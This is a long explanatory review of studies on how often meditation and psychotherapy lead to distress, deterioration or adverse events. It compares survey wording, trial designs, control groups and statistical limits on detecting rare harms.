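Most of the distress in Goldberg and colleagues' survey was infrequent. Of the 434 people, 19.8% said they had distressing experiences rarely, and 2.5% had them regularly or frequently. Impairment was also mostly slight, with 7.1% "somewhat" impaired, 2.3% moderately and 0.2% (one person) severely. Symptoms lasted a month or more for 10.4%, but impairment lasted that long for only 1.2% (five people). With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.7%.

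### Surveys of established meditators

Three online surveys put one general question to people with an established practice. About a quarter said yes each time, although the questions differed.

In *Unwanted effects*, Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues (2017) asked 342 people with at least two months' meditation experience whether meditation had ever caused them "unwanted" or "adverse" reactions. They defined "unwanted" as not normally expected and "adverse" as potentially harmful to health, so harmless surprises and medical problems both counted. Eighty-seven (25.4%) said yes.

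The paper describes most of these effects as mild and passing, but about half of the 87 people gave no details, and they could have fared better or worse than those who did. Of the 43 who said how long the effect lasted, 34 said it was temporary and nine said it was continuous. Of the 44 who answered questions about consequences, 11 had stopped meditating and five had sought help from a medical centre or therapist.

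In *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,232 people who meditated at least once a week. They asked about "particularly unpleasant experiences" that people thought their practice might have caused, and gave examples such as fear and an altered sense of self. They avoided words like "adverse" so as not to tell people how to judge the experience. Of those surveyed, 25.6% reported such experiences, but they weren't asked how severe the experiences were or how long they lasted.

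*Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* fills part of that gap. Its team asked 1,370 regular meditators the same question without the examples, and 22% said yes. Those people then graded the severity on a five-level scale:

- 8.9% of the whole sample reported a mild effect without consequences.
- 8.8% reported a moderate, distressing effect.
- 3.1% reported a severe effect that called for countermeasures.
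- 0.9% reported a very severe effect with lasting consequences.
- 0.2%, or three people, reported an effect that threatened their life or put them in hospital.

*Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* counts effects as adverse if they were at least "moderate", and 13% of respondents reported such effects. Counting only from the next level up, effects that called for countermeasures, would lower the figure to 4.2%.

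### Rates after an eight-week course

For *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, Britton and colleagues interviewed 96 people who had taken one of three versions of an eight-week programme. Most were middle-aged women who wanted to manage anxiety, depression or stress. In the 44-item interview, 83% reported a side effect, 58% an adverse one, and 37% one that negatively affected their functioning. Lasting bad effects occurred in 6% to 14%. The 6% figure represents about six people whose impairment lasted more than a month. Brown University describes this rate as similar to that in other psychological treatments, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

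How an experience felt did not always match how it affected the person's life. Dissociation, or feeling detached, was not always unpleasant and could be a relief to someone with severe anxiety, but it tended to predict more serious and longer-lasting impairment. A survey limited to unpleasant experiences could therefore miss some of the people who most need help.

After an eight-week course, 37% of these people reported an effect on functioning, while only 9% to 11% of the two national samples reported impairment from a lifetime of meditation, even though a longer period should give people more chances to come to harm. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different methods. Britton and colleagues asked about the consequences of each experience in turn, soon after the course, whereas Goldberg and colleagues asked one question about all such experiences together, often years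 later. Someone might report a bad night that made work harder the next day in the interview, but not think of it when answering the survey. The course participants may also have been more vulnerable, since many had enrolled because they were struggling.

The 84 schoolteachers and 74 university students who took a shorter version of such a course answered a much more demanding question. Their questionnaire defined harm as being worse off "in any way" than they would have been without the course. About 4% of the teachers and 3% of the students reported harm at the end of the course, and 7% of the students did six weeks later. All but one of these people rated the course "somewhat" harmful. Two of the three teachers who gave that rating retracted it in their written comments, and one of them called the word "a bit drastic".

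Almost none of the people who said the course had harmed them had symptom scores that had reliably worsened. The only exception was a student at the six-week follow-up. All seven teachers whose anxiety or depression had worsened said the course had not harmed them at all. They may have been right, since something else in their lives could have caused the change. Similar percentages from the two methods, here 2% to 7% from each, therefore don't show that both methods identified the same people. A study that uses only one method will miss most of the cases the other would find.

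The table arranges the main results from the broadest definition to the narrowest.

| What counted | How researchers asked | Period | Study | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unusual experience, pleasant or not | Inventory | Lifetime | Van Dam and colleagues | 96.6% |
| Any side effect, pleasant or not | 44-item interview | Eight-week course | Britton and colleagues | 83% |
| At least one listed symptom | Checklist | Lifetime | Van Dam and colleagues | 78.3% |
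| At least one listed symptom | Checklist | Lifetime | Goldberg and colleagues | 50.0% |
| Anything unpleasant or harmful | Inventory | Lifetime | Van Dam and colleagues | 58.4% |
| Adverse side effect | 44-item interview | Eight-week course | Britton and colleagues | 58% |
| Challenging, difficult or distressing experience | One question | Lifetime | Goldberg and colleagues | 32.3% |
| Challenging, difficult or distressing experience | One question | Lifetime | Van Dam and colleagues | 31.4% |
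| "Particularly unpleasant" experience | One question with examples | Lifetime | Schlosser and colleagues | 25.6% |
| Unwanted or adverse reaction | One question | Lifetime | Cebolla and colleagues | 25.4% |
| "Particularly unpleasant" experience | One question without examples | Lifetime | Pauly and colleagues | 22% |
| Moderate or worse effect | Severity scale | Lifetime | Pauly and colleagues | 13% |
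| Negative effect on functioning | 44-item interview | Eight-week course | Britton and colleagues | 37% |
| Any functional impairment | One question | Lifetime | Goldberg and colleagues | 10.6% |
| Any functional impairment | Survey | Lifetime | Van Dam and colleagues | 9.1% |
| Worse off than without the course | One question with a definition | Course and six weeks after | Teachers and students | 3% to 7% |
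| Impairment for over a month | 44-item interview | Eight-week course | Britton and colleagues | 6% |
| Impairment for a month or more | One question | Lifetime | Goldberg and colleagues | 1.2% |
| Threat to life or hospital admission | Severity scale | Lifetime | Pauly and colleagues | 0.2% |

### Why specific questions find more

Britton and colleagues provide the cleanest test of wording because they asked the same people about the same course in both ways. They used the 44 specific questions and an open question about any unexpected, unpleasant, adverse or challenging experiences. According to Brown University, the open question underestimated the true rate by 70%, so it captured only about three in ten cases.

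People may not think of a week of poor sleep as an "adverse experience" until someone asks about sleep. Some don't report problems because they feel ashamed or want to please the teacher. Britton points out that teachers often ask a whole class whether anyone had challenges that week, but people are more honest when someone other than the teacher asks them specific questions in private.

The rate also depends on the length of the list. Suppose each item had a 4% chance of applying to a given person, independently of the others. About 34% of people would say yes to at least one item on a ten-item list, and 83% would on a 44-item list. So the share of people who report at least one item is a poor summary of a long list, particularly when the items vary in seriousness.

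Checklist answers may still reflect real problems. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, an average of 19% of people ticked each of the ten specific symptoms. If those ticks had been scattered at random, about 88% of people would have ticked at least one. Only half did, and they averaged nearly four each. This pattern would be expected if some people had a real cluster of problems, but it could also arise if some people say yes more readily. The most common symptoms were anxiety (27.0%), reliving past trauma (25.8%) and emotional sensitivity (22.8%).

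That checklist also had no accurate answer for brief symptoms. Participants reported how long each symptom had lasted, and the shortest option after "never" was "for a few days to 1 week". Someone who felt anxious for one evening might have ticked either, so the checklist could have missed brief episodes or recorded them as longer than they were.

It also matters whether people are asked about cause. Schlosser and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 1,120 meditators in which 32% reported "disturbing feelings of fear, dread, or terror" during or just after meditating. In their own survey, fewer people (25.6%) reported "particularly unpleasant" experiences, even though terror sounds much worse. One possible reason is that people in the earlier survey only had to say when the feelings occurred, not whether meditation caused them.

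Reported rates of harm are lowest when researchers don't ask participants about it. Schlosser and colleagues cite a review of mindfulness-based programmes in which only 36 of 231 eligible trials included any statement on adverse events. In those 36 trials, about 1% of 4,031 participants reported one. A wider review cited by Goldberg and colleagues put the rate at 3.7% in experimental studies and 33.2% in observational ones. Schlosser and colleagues add that waiting for complaints probably makes harm look rarer and more extreme than it is, because only the worst cases get noticed.

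The specific questions are therefore better for estimating how many people had a given experience, but no better for identifying its cause. Anxiety, headaches and poor sleep are common in people who have never meditated. Beloborodova and colleagues describe a disagreement between researchers who see widespread undetected harm and others who see mostly ordinary stress, which only studies with comparison groups can settle.

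### Memory and missing people

Most of these surveys asked about a lifetime of practice. People in Goldberg and colleagues' sample had first tried meditation an average of 14 years earlier, so they could easily have forgotten some bad experiences or wrongly come to blame meditation for others. *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* adds that lifetime answers can't give the rate for any particular programme. Someone about to start an eight-week course learns little from the fact that a third of people have had a difficult experience at some time, in some kind of meditation.

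Schlosser and colleagues found no association between meditators' years of practice and whether they reported difficulties. Long-term meditators should report far more difficulties if these occur at a steady rate and people remember them. Perhaps most difficulties come early, or people forget them, or those who have them quit and so are missing from surveys of regular meditators. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and a single survey can't distinguish between them. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a protocol for a study that follows meditators over time, gives memory and self-selection as reasons for this design.

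Self-selection can push the rate either way. Cebolla and colleagues' invitation said that the study was about unexpected or unwanted effects, which may have attracted people who had experienced them. Schlosser and colleagues described their survey in neutral terms and got almost the same rate, so the invitation may not have mattered much, although the two surveys also asked different questions. Requiring an established practice lowers the rate, because it excludes people who tried meditation, felt awful and quit. Many people also dropped out of the surveys themselves. Only 15.8% of the 11,143 people who started Pauly and colleagues' questionnaire finished it.

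Goldberg and colleagues' survey is the least affected by these problems. They recruited from the general public, included people who had stopped meditating, and got answers from 92% of the meditators they invited back. But their sample was older and better educated than the country as a whole, and it consisted of people who sign up for paid online surveys. Only 7% had been on a residential retreat, so the survey provides little evidence about the intensive practice behind many of the most severe case reports.

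### Glad to have meditated, even so

Of the people in that survey who reported a difficult experience, 87.9% were glad they had practised meditation, compared with 88.7% of the whole sample. About 17 of the 140 people with a difficult experience were not glad, compared with about 32 of the 294 without one, who perhaps found meditation dull or useless. Asking people whether they are glad they meditated is therefore a poor way to detect harm, because most of those who were not glad had reported no difficult experience.

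The result suggests that, for most people, the adverse effects were tolerable or the benefits outweighed them. Many of the participants who reported adverse effects to Britton and colleagues had also become less depressed. But only five people in Goldberg and colleagues' sample had impairment that lasted a month or more, too few to show how people feel after serious harm. Meditation itself may also affect the answers. Britton notes that meditators often learn to see their experiences as unproblematic and to accept them as they are, which could make some of them both glad to have practised and slow to report a problem.

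## Does meditation cause the distress that people report?

To find out how much of meditators' distress would have happened anyway, researchers have compared them with people who browsed the internet, waited for a course, or signed up for a meditation app but never meditated. Most of the results favour meditation. One explanation is that people blame it for distress they would have had anyway. Another is that it harms a few people but helps enough others to outweigh this in the totals.

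### Ten minutes of meditation or ten minutes online

The largest of these comparisons is *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, a randomised trial that Otto Simonsson and colleagues published in September 2026. They recruited 5,049 adults online, in samples that matched the US and UK populations on age, sex and ethnicity. A quarter listened to a mindfulness recording, a quarter to one on self-compassion and a quarter to one on gratitude. The rest used the internet as they normally would. Half of each group spent five minutes on their task and half spent ten, and nobody could move on until the time was up.

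Everyone was then asked whether they had had a distressing experience during the task they had just completed. The question doesn't mention meditation or ask what caused the distress, so participants didn't need to identify the cause correctly to answer accurately. Because they were randomly assigned to tasks, comparing the groups' answers can show whether meditation caused distress.

Overall, 4.1% said yes, and meditators were no more likely to say so than internet users. The odds ratio was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.47. (A group's odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so 1 means no difference.)

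The interval matters more than the estimate here. If 4% of the internet users felt distressed, their odds of distress were 4 ÷ 96, or 0.0417. At the top of the interval, the meditators' odds would be 1.47 times as high, or 0.0613, which is a risk of 0.0613 ÷ 1.0613, or 5.8%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from about 0.9 fewer to about 1.8 more cases of distress per 100 people who meditate. An extra 1.8 per 100 would be many people among millions of users, but these cases are distress during a short recording, which is much less serious than lasting harm.

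The team also measured negative mood before and after the task, and it rose by more than a small preset amount in 7.1% of people. Meditation cut the odds of such a rise by 37% (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.50 to 0.80), which works out to about 6% of meditators and 10% of internet users. The three kinds of meditation did not differ clearly on either measure.

People who had ten minutes were more likely to report distress than people who had five (odds ratio 1.42, interval 1.07 to 1.89). This figure pools the meditators with the internet users, so it doesn't by itself show that more meditation does more harm. The effect of length did not differ significantly between the two groups. Perhaps a longer task of any kind leaves more time for something upsetting to happen. But only about 50 internet users reported distress, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

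For negative mood, the effect of length did differ between the groups. The published odds ratios imply roughly these rates:

| Length of task | Meditators whose negative mood rose | Internet users whose negative mood rose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6% | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 7% | 8% |

Meditation's advantage over browsing the internet was large at five minutes and nearly gone at ten. Most of the change came from the internet users, who did better with more time, though neither group's change was significant on its own. Sessions this short can't show whether meditation would do worse than browsing at half an hour. The overall figure of 0.63 probably overstates the advantage of a ten-minute session.

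Ordinary internet use is also a poor baseline, because nobody recorded what people looked at and some may have read upsetting news. If browsing upsets people, meditation could upset just as many and the trial would show no difference. The trial is therefore more useful for judging whether a recording is riskier than whatever else someone would do with their phone. It is weaker evidence that meditation causes no distress. It also ended as soon as people had rated their mood, so it can't show whether any distress lasted until the next day.

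### App users who hardly meditated

Beloborodova and colleagues looked at longer use in two studies of the Healthy Minds Program, an app that combines guided meditations with short talks on the science of wellbeing. The first study followed 351 American undergraduates for two weeks in 2021, and the second followed 530 adults from all 50 states for four weeks in 2024. All of them had raised levels of anxiety or depression at the start. At the end, 315 people in the first study and 396 in the second answered questions about adverse experiences. (The paper's abstract gives 594 for the second study, but the results use 396.)

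In the first study, 27.9% reported an adverse experience and 6.7% reported some functional impairment. In the second, the figures were 10.1% and 3%. Wording probably explains part of the gap, because the first study asked about "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences and the second asked only about distressing ones. The adults in the second study were also less anxious to begin with, and they meditated for about a third as long. Of the 21 students who reported impairment, 14 said it lasted a day or less and three said it lasted more than a week.

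Both studies were randomised trials, but they compared versions of the same app, so neither had a control group assigned not to meditate. The students did either one 20-minute session or two 10-minute sessions a day. The adults used the app on a phone or on the web, with its modules in one of two orders.

Beloborodova and colleagues conclude that these experiences "were not caused by meditation", based on 47 people in the second study who did little or no guided meditation. The researchers paid participants for filling in surveys, whether or not they meditated, and some took advantage of this. Thirty-one did only a guided introduction of about five minutes, and 16 listened to talks without doing any guided meditation. These 47 people reported adverse experiences about as often as everyone else, but the researchers list the lack of a control group as a limitation.

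That conclusion is too strong. At a rate of 10%, only about five of the 47 would report an adverse experience. If meditation doubled the risk, from 5% in people who didn't meditate to 10% in people who did, a comparison with 47 people would detect this less than one time in ten. Participants also completed a checklist of ten symptoms, and 41.9% ticked at least one. That gives the comparison more cases, but the margin of error is still about 15 percentage points either way.

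The 47 people also chose not to meditate. Some may have been too stressed or too busy, which would raise their rate of bad experiences regardless of the app. Others may have tried the introduction, disliked how it felt and stopped, in which case meditation would have caused distress that is counted here as background. The main question was also about distress that seemed to come from using the app, so someone who felt worse after a talk about their sense of self could truthfully say yes without having meditated.

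Participants used the checklist to report symptoms that had occurred "as a result of meditation", and those who had meditated for five minutes or not at all ticked items at much the same rate as the rest. A five-minute introduction is unlikely to have caused all of those symptoms, so at least some people blame meditation for things it didn't cause. The study is too small to estimate how many.

Two other findings from the app studies add little support for the same explanation. In the first study, students who meditated for longer were no more likely to report adverse experiences. If meditation were the cause, more of it should lead to more adverse experiences, but students who felt bad may have cut back, which would hide the pattern. Students who were more depressed or anxious at the start also reported more adverse experiences. This fits both explanations, because such students would have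 more bad days anyway and might also find meditation harder to tolerate.

The published rates could be too low, because people who feel worse may be less likely to answer the final questions about adverse experiences. About 10% of the students and 25% of the adults never answered them. If all of these people had had an adverse experience, which is very unlikely, the rates would rise to 35.3% for the students and 32.8% for the adults.

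The studies also left out many of the people clinicians worry about. Both excluded experienced meditators. The first excluded students with severe depression, and the second excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or mania, or with a serious alcohol or drug problem.

Some of the researchers have ties to the app. Richard Davidson, one of the senior authors, is the founder and president of Humin, the nonprofit behind it, and another author on the paper by Beloborodova and colleagues lists Humin as an affiliation. The paper discloses Davidson's role, and the data and analysis code are public. The trial of brief practices used recordings from the same app and shares three authors with the app studies. One of them, Simon Goldberg, also led the US survey in which about a third of meditators reported difficult experiences, so these researchers have not avoided unfavourable findings. But much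 of the reassuring evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and trials by other teams would make it more convincing.

### Comparisons with a waiting list

Comparing meditators with people on a waiting list solves part of the control-group problem. Beloborodova and colleagues summarise three earlier trials of digital meditation training, with between 343 and 2,315 participants, that randomly assigned people either to start the training or to wait. In all three, symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened in significantly fewer of the people who got the training. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence than anything from the 47 app users. It suggests that the training prevented more worsening than it caused. But participants in these trials weren't specifically asked about distressing experiences, so the results can't show whether meditation frightened people or left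 them feeling unreal for a time without raising their final symptom scores.

Hirshberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction*, made a similar comparison for the eight-week course. They compared 2,155 people who had paid to take the course through a community clinic, and 156 who took it in three randomised trials, with 118 people on those trials' waiting lists. They measured harm in several ways, including any increase in symptoms and an increase of more than 35%. They found no more harm with the course than on the waiting list on any outcome. The clinic participants were significantly less likely than people on the waiting list to get worse on many outcomes, and the researchers suggest that the course may protect people from harm.

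The psychologist Nicholas Van Dam, who later led the survey of 886 American meditators, objected to this in a letter to the same journal. The letter, *Underestimating harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction* (Van Dam and Galante, 2020), criticised both the data and the comparison. About 23% of the clinic participants had missing data. Hirshberg and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates that took account of gender and year of participation, but not of whether someone had left because they felt worse. They also measured symptoms only up to the end of the course, but serious problems might not appear until afterwards, when people carry on alone and go on retreats, as teachers encourage them to do.

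A more basic weakness in the claim of protection is that the clinic participants were not randomly assigned, and they started out about one standard deviation more distressed than the people in the trials. People that distressed would probably have improved somewhat anyway, so they could have looked better than calmer people on a waiting list even if the course did nothing. The 156 and the 118 were randomly assigned, but a comparison of that size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of worsening from 5% to 10%.

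Van Dam and Galante also question whether waiting lists are a fair comparison. People who join a trial hoping for help and then learn they must wait may get worse because they expect to. Physical symptoms on the waiting list worsened by 0.64 standard deviations, which is a lot for people who were only waiting. If the trial itself made them worse, a mildly harmful course could look harmless by comparison. The same objection applies to the three trials of digital training. A better comparison would be a course without meditation that takes as much time and raises as much hope.

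Hirshberg, Goldberg and colleagues replied in *Response to Van Dam and Galante's correspondence* (2021). The two sides partly agree. The critics think the course probably helps most people who take it, and Hirshberg and colleagues had called for more research on the small proportion who come to harm. The critics are right that the study can't show that the course protects people from harm. But the study does make a large increase in harm unlikely, because such an increase would probably have shown up in the 2,155 sets of records despite these weaknesses.

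Symptom scores also miss much of what happens during a course. In *Feasibility of a Virtual Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction Intervention*, a pilot trial for people with chronic pain, participants noted 26 adverse events in their journals, including one flashback during a mindfulness exercise. They reported none by email or when teachers asked about difficulties in class. Half of the 26 were tiredness or pain during the exercises. Even these are hard to attribute to the exercises, since people with chronic pain are often tired and in pain at other times.

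### A mindfulness course and altered states

A further trial suggests that mindfulness training causes some of the stranger experiences that meditators describe. *Altered states of consciousness caused by a mindfulness-based programme* (Galante, Montero-Marín and colleagues, 2024) reports on 670 University of Cambridge students without severe mental illness. The team randomly assigned half to an eight-week mindfulness course plus the university's usual mental health support, and half to the usual support alone. A year later, students could answer extra questions about altered states, such as feeling that they had no body or that everything had merged into one. The questions came from a scale normally used in studies of psychedelic drugs. Students rated the extent to which they had had each experience in the past year when not under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

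The scale did not mention meditation, so both groups could answer it on the same terms. Of the 205 students who took part, 197 had usable scores.

| Experience in the past year | Mindfulness course (100 students) | Usual support (97 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Unity, such as everything coming together as one | 61% | 45% |
| Disembodiment | 42% | 26% |
| Ordinary things taking on a new or strange meaning | 52% | 38% |
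| Sounds changing what a person sees | 24% | 11% |
| Loss of control or difficulty thinking | 61% | 66% |
| Anxiety | 54% | 64% |

(For unity, the paper prints 58.1% and 41.9%, but these are each group's share of the 105 students who reported it.)

These percentages include any score above zero on a scale from 0 to 100, and most scores were low. Students on the course who reported disembodiment scored 20 on average. The course roughly doubled the odds of unity, disembodiment and the mixing of sound and sight. It did not raise anxiety, which was, if anything, less common.

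The differences between the groups are uncertain. Galante and colleagues compared eleven kinds of experience, so at least one could easily have differed by chance, and none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for this. They added the questions after the trial had begun, and fewer than a third of the students answered them. Students who had taken the course may also have been quicker to notice such experiences or to take the questions literally. For example, one student might read "feeling like a puppet" as losing control of their limbs, while another might read it as being bossed around by a flatmate.

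The link with practice was stronger. Students who had spent more hours in formal meditation reported more unity, bliss, spiritual experiences, insight, disembodiment and changed meanings, and these results remained significant after correction. The effects were small. Each extra hour was associated with 0.11 more points of disembodiment on a 100-point scale, so the course group's average of 30 hours would correspond to about three points. However, the hours were not assigned at random, and people prone to such states may enjoy meditating more and so do more of it.

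Altered states are not harms in themselves. Anxiety was the only state on the scale that predicted how distressed the students were at the end of the year. During the main trial, 20 students on the course and 25 with usual support crossed a preset threshold for psychological distress. One student left the course because it seemed unhelpful and brought up unwanted issues.

The Cambridge results fit quite well with the trial of brief practices. Mindfulness training may well make some people more likely to feel detached from their bodies without making the average person more anxious. A study that measures only anxiety and mood would miss this effect, including in the small number of people for whom detachment is the problem. In interviews after eight-week courses, dissociation tended to predict longer-lasting impairment.

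### Harms too rare to show up

Background distress probably accounts for much of what people report after short sessions with an app. The six-day retreat study also suggests this explanation, since most unpleasant experiences were about as common among the people who stayed at home. But background distress doesn't easily explain the people whose symptoms eased when they stopped meditating and returned when they resumed, or the man who became psychotic on two retreats nine years apart. Meditation could have harmed these people even if every trial described above is correct.

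A trial can find that a meditation course reduces the risk of getting worse even if the course seriously harms some people. Imagine a trial with 1,000 people on a course and 1,000 on a waiting list, where 120 of those waiting get worse. The course prevents 40 such cases but pushes five people who would have been fine into a serious crisis. That leaves 85 people worse on the course, compared with 120 on the waiting list, so the researchers correctly report that the course significantly reduced the risk of getting worse. But readers can't tell from these totals that the course caused five of the 85 cases.

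Researchers could look for the five by counting severe outcomes separately, but most trials have far too few people for this. None of the 315 students in the first Healthy Minds study reported severe impairment, though the risk could still be above zero. A shortcut called the rule of three shows roughly how high it could be.

If the true rate of severe impairment is p, the chance that one person escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people in a study escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

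(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 315 people, the limit is 3/315, so a study with no severe cases is still compatible with a rate of just under 1%. If a million people used the app in the same way, up to 9,500 could have severe impairment.

The second study had one severe case among the 396 people who answered. The rule of three applies only when there are no cases, but the standard calculation gives a range from almost zero to about 1.4%. Nobody knows whether the app caused that case. The upper limits from both studies cover severe impairment that people attributed to the app or to meditation, and some of those people may have been wrong.

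A study would need about 3,000 people without a single case to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. Testing whether meditation adds to a rare problem takes even more people, because some cases will occur without it. Suppose three in every 1,000 people become severely impaired over a few weeks without meditating, and meditation doubles that to six. A trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of the three waiting-list trials of digital training had 2,315 people in total.

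Even a trial that large would give a useful limit only for people like its participants. If it excluded everyone with a history of psychosis or mania, as the second Healthy Minds study did, its results would offer little reassurance to someone with that history who downloads the app on their own.

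## How many people get worse during psychotherapy?

In most trials, between 1% and 7% of patients get worse during psychotherapy, and more people get worse in the control groups. When researchers instead give patients a list of possible negative effects, more than half usually report at least one and attribute it to the treatment. The two results are compatible because a patient whose symptoms are improving can still sleep badly for a week or be upset by old memories.

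*Contextualizing the negative effects of psychotherapy* (Rosendahl, Klatte and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence on frequency into randomised trials, naturalistic studies (which follow patients in ordinary care) and surveys of people looking back on their treatment. A second 2025 review, by three of the same researchers, shows how much estimates can vary by source. According to Simply Psychology's *The Unspoken Risks of Psychotherapy*, it reports adverse events in over 10% of patients in trials, and negative effects in 20% to 94% of people who answer specific questionnaires. It also covers 1,482 formal complaints in Germany, 22.8% of which cited sexual boundary violations. Complaints can reveal misconduct that a trial would never record, but they can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many patients had grounds to complain but didn't.

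### Depression

*Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 randomised trials that compared therapy with a control group and reported how many people got significantly worse. Patients in therapy were 61% less likely to get worse than those in the control groups (relative risk 0.39). The median rate of worsening in the therapy groups was 4%, though it was above 10% in some trials.

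On these figures, therapists would have to treat 20 people to prevent one case of deterioration, a difference of five cases per 100. Combined with the relative risk, this implies that about eight in 100 people get worse without therapy and three in 100 with it.

Only 6% of the trials that compared therapy with a control group reported deterioration, so the result leaves out roughly 280 trials. Teams whose patients did badly may have preferred not to publish how many got worse. But teams that worry about harm may be more likely to count it, which would bias the result the other way.

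Therapy improves the average score, which is an indirect reason to expect less deterioration with therapy in the other trials too. If everyone's scores shift towards improvement, fewer people cross the threshold for getting worse. Suppose changes in symptoms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a person must worsen by 9 points to count. If untreated people improve by 3 points on average, 11.5% of them will cross the threshold. If treated people improve by 8 points on average, only 4.5% will. But this works only if therapy doesn't make outcomes more varied. If it helped some people a great deal and hurt others, so that the standard deviation rose to 15, about 13% of treated people would cross the threshold, which is more than without treatment, even though the average patient did better.

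Researchers disagree about how many young people with depression get worse during psychotherapy. One meta-analysis implied that about one in 17 did. McAleavey (2022) replied in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* that the meta-analysis had misinterpreted the reliable change index, which can miss moderate worsening, and that the right figure was one in five.

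### Post-traumatic stress

Trials of treatments for post-traumatic stress are a good place to look for harm, because many therapists assume that exposure to traumatic memories is more distressing than other treatments. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder* (Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, 2022) pooled 56 of these trials, in which 4,230 patients completed the assessment after treatment. Most of the trials that reported deterioration measured it with the reliable change index.

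In trials comparing therapy with waiting lists and similar controls, 0.8% of patients got worse with therapy and 11.1% without it. The published relative risk is 0.21, which would put the therapy rate nearer 2%. Unlike the simple rates, the relative risk leaves out trials in which nobody in either group got worse.

About 5% of controls who got some other form of attention, such as usual care, got worse, a lower rate than among people on waiting lists. These were different trials with different patients, but the gap is what one would expect if waiting itself makes some people worse, as Van Dam and Galante suspected in the mindfulness trials. The rate with therapy was still lower than in these controls, at about 0.5%. At follow-up, an average of about five months after treatment, the rates were 2.8% with therapy and 7.9% with these controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

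When researchers compared trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy with other therapies, 4% to 5% of its patients deteriorated, several times its rate in the trials with control groups. The rate therefore depends heavily on who enrols and how researchers measure change, and it isn't a forecast for an individual patient. The other therapies had similar deterioration rates, and their patients had nearly twice the risk of a serious adverse event as patients in trauma-focused therapy, so these trials are no evidence that trauma-focused therapy is more dangerous. However, only 56 (36%) of the 157 trials that might have qualified reported on harms.

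### Adverse events of every kind

Symptom scores don't capture suicide attempts or hospital admissions, so some researchers also count adverse events. *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* (Klatte et al., 2023) reviewed 85 trials with 14,420 participants who had the most common mental disorders. More than one in ten participants had an adverse event, and more than one in 21 had a serious one.

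Adverse events can have any cause, so these figures may be less alarming than they sound next to the trauma trials, where serious events affected 1% to 3% of patients. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial for socially anxious university students, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. For most of the events that Klatte and colleagues found, nobody had established whether the therapy was involved.

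About 60% of the 85 trials explicitly reported harmful events, a far higher share than among the depression trials. One likely reason is that Klatte and colleagues counted several kinds of harm, while Cuijpers and colleagues looked only for deterioration rates. Klatte and colleagues also started from published study protocols, and researchers who publish a plan in advance may be more careful about harm.

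A report of "no adverse events" isn't always reliable either. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* reviewed seven studies that reported none. All seven had recorded signs of adverse events, such as new or worsening symptoms, but hadn't labeled them as such.

### Treatment over the internet

Internet treatments teach cognitive behavioural therapy techniques through online lessons and exercises. In guided versions, a therapist or coach gives feedback, often by message. In self-guided versions, nobody helps with the content, and a participant may get worse without anyone noticing.

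For depression, two teams obtained every participant's original records from many trials, so they could apply the reliable change index to everyone. Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, found that guided programmes had a lower average risk of deterioration than control conditions, though they thought some patients with little education might face a higher risk.

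Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, did the same for self-guided programmes, with 3,805 participants from 13 trials. After treatment, 5.8% of people given a programme had got reliably worse, compared with 9.1% of controls. When the team counted everyone whose score had worsened by even one point, the rates were 26.2% and 35.3%.

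Missing data make this result less secure. About 28% of the treated group gave no scores at the end, compared with 22% of the controls. Karyotaki and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which assume that people who left did about as well as similar people who stayed. Among treated people who did give scores, 6.1% had got worse. If about 17% of the treated people who left had also got worse, treatment would have no advantage, assuming the missing controls resembled the other controls. That rate would be nearly three times the rate among those who stayed, which is a large gap, but people who feel that a programme is making them worse have a reason to quit.

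The evidence on mental health apps is weaker. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found 171 app trials, 55 of which reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% got worse, and the comparison with control groups was inconclusive. If 8% of controls got worse, the interval around that comparison would allow a rate between 5.1% and 8.1% among app users. Any increase in the total number of people who got worse was therefore probably small, at least in the trials that reported it.

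| Treatment | Compared with | Worse with treatment | Worse without | Ratio (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for depression | Control groups | 4% (median) | Not pooled | Relative risk 0.39 (0.27 to 0.57) | Cuijpers and colleagues |
| Therapy for post-traumatic stress | Waiting list or similar | 0.8% | 11.1% | Relative risk 0.21 (0.15 to 0.28) | Hoppen and colleagues |
| Therapy for post-traumatic stress | Active controls | About 0.5% | About 5% | Relative risk 0.36 (0.14 to 0.92) | Hoppen and colleagues |
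| Self-guided internet therapy for depression | Control groups | 5.8% | 9.1% | Odds ratio 0.62 (0.46 to 0.83) | Karyotaki and colleagues |
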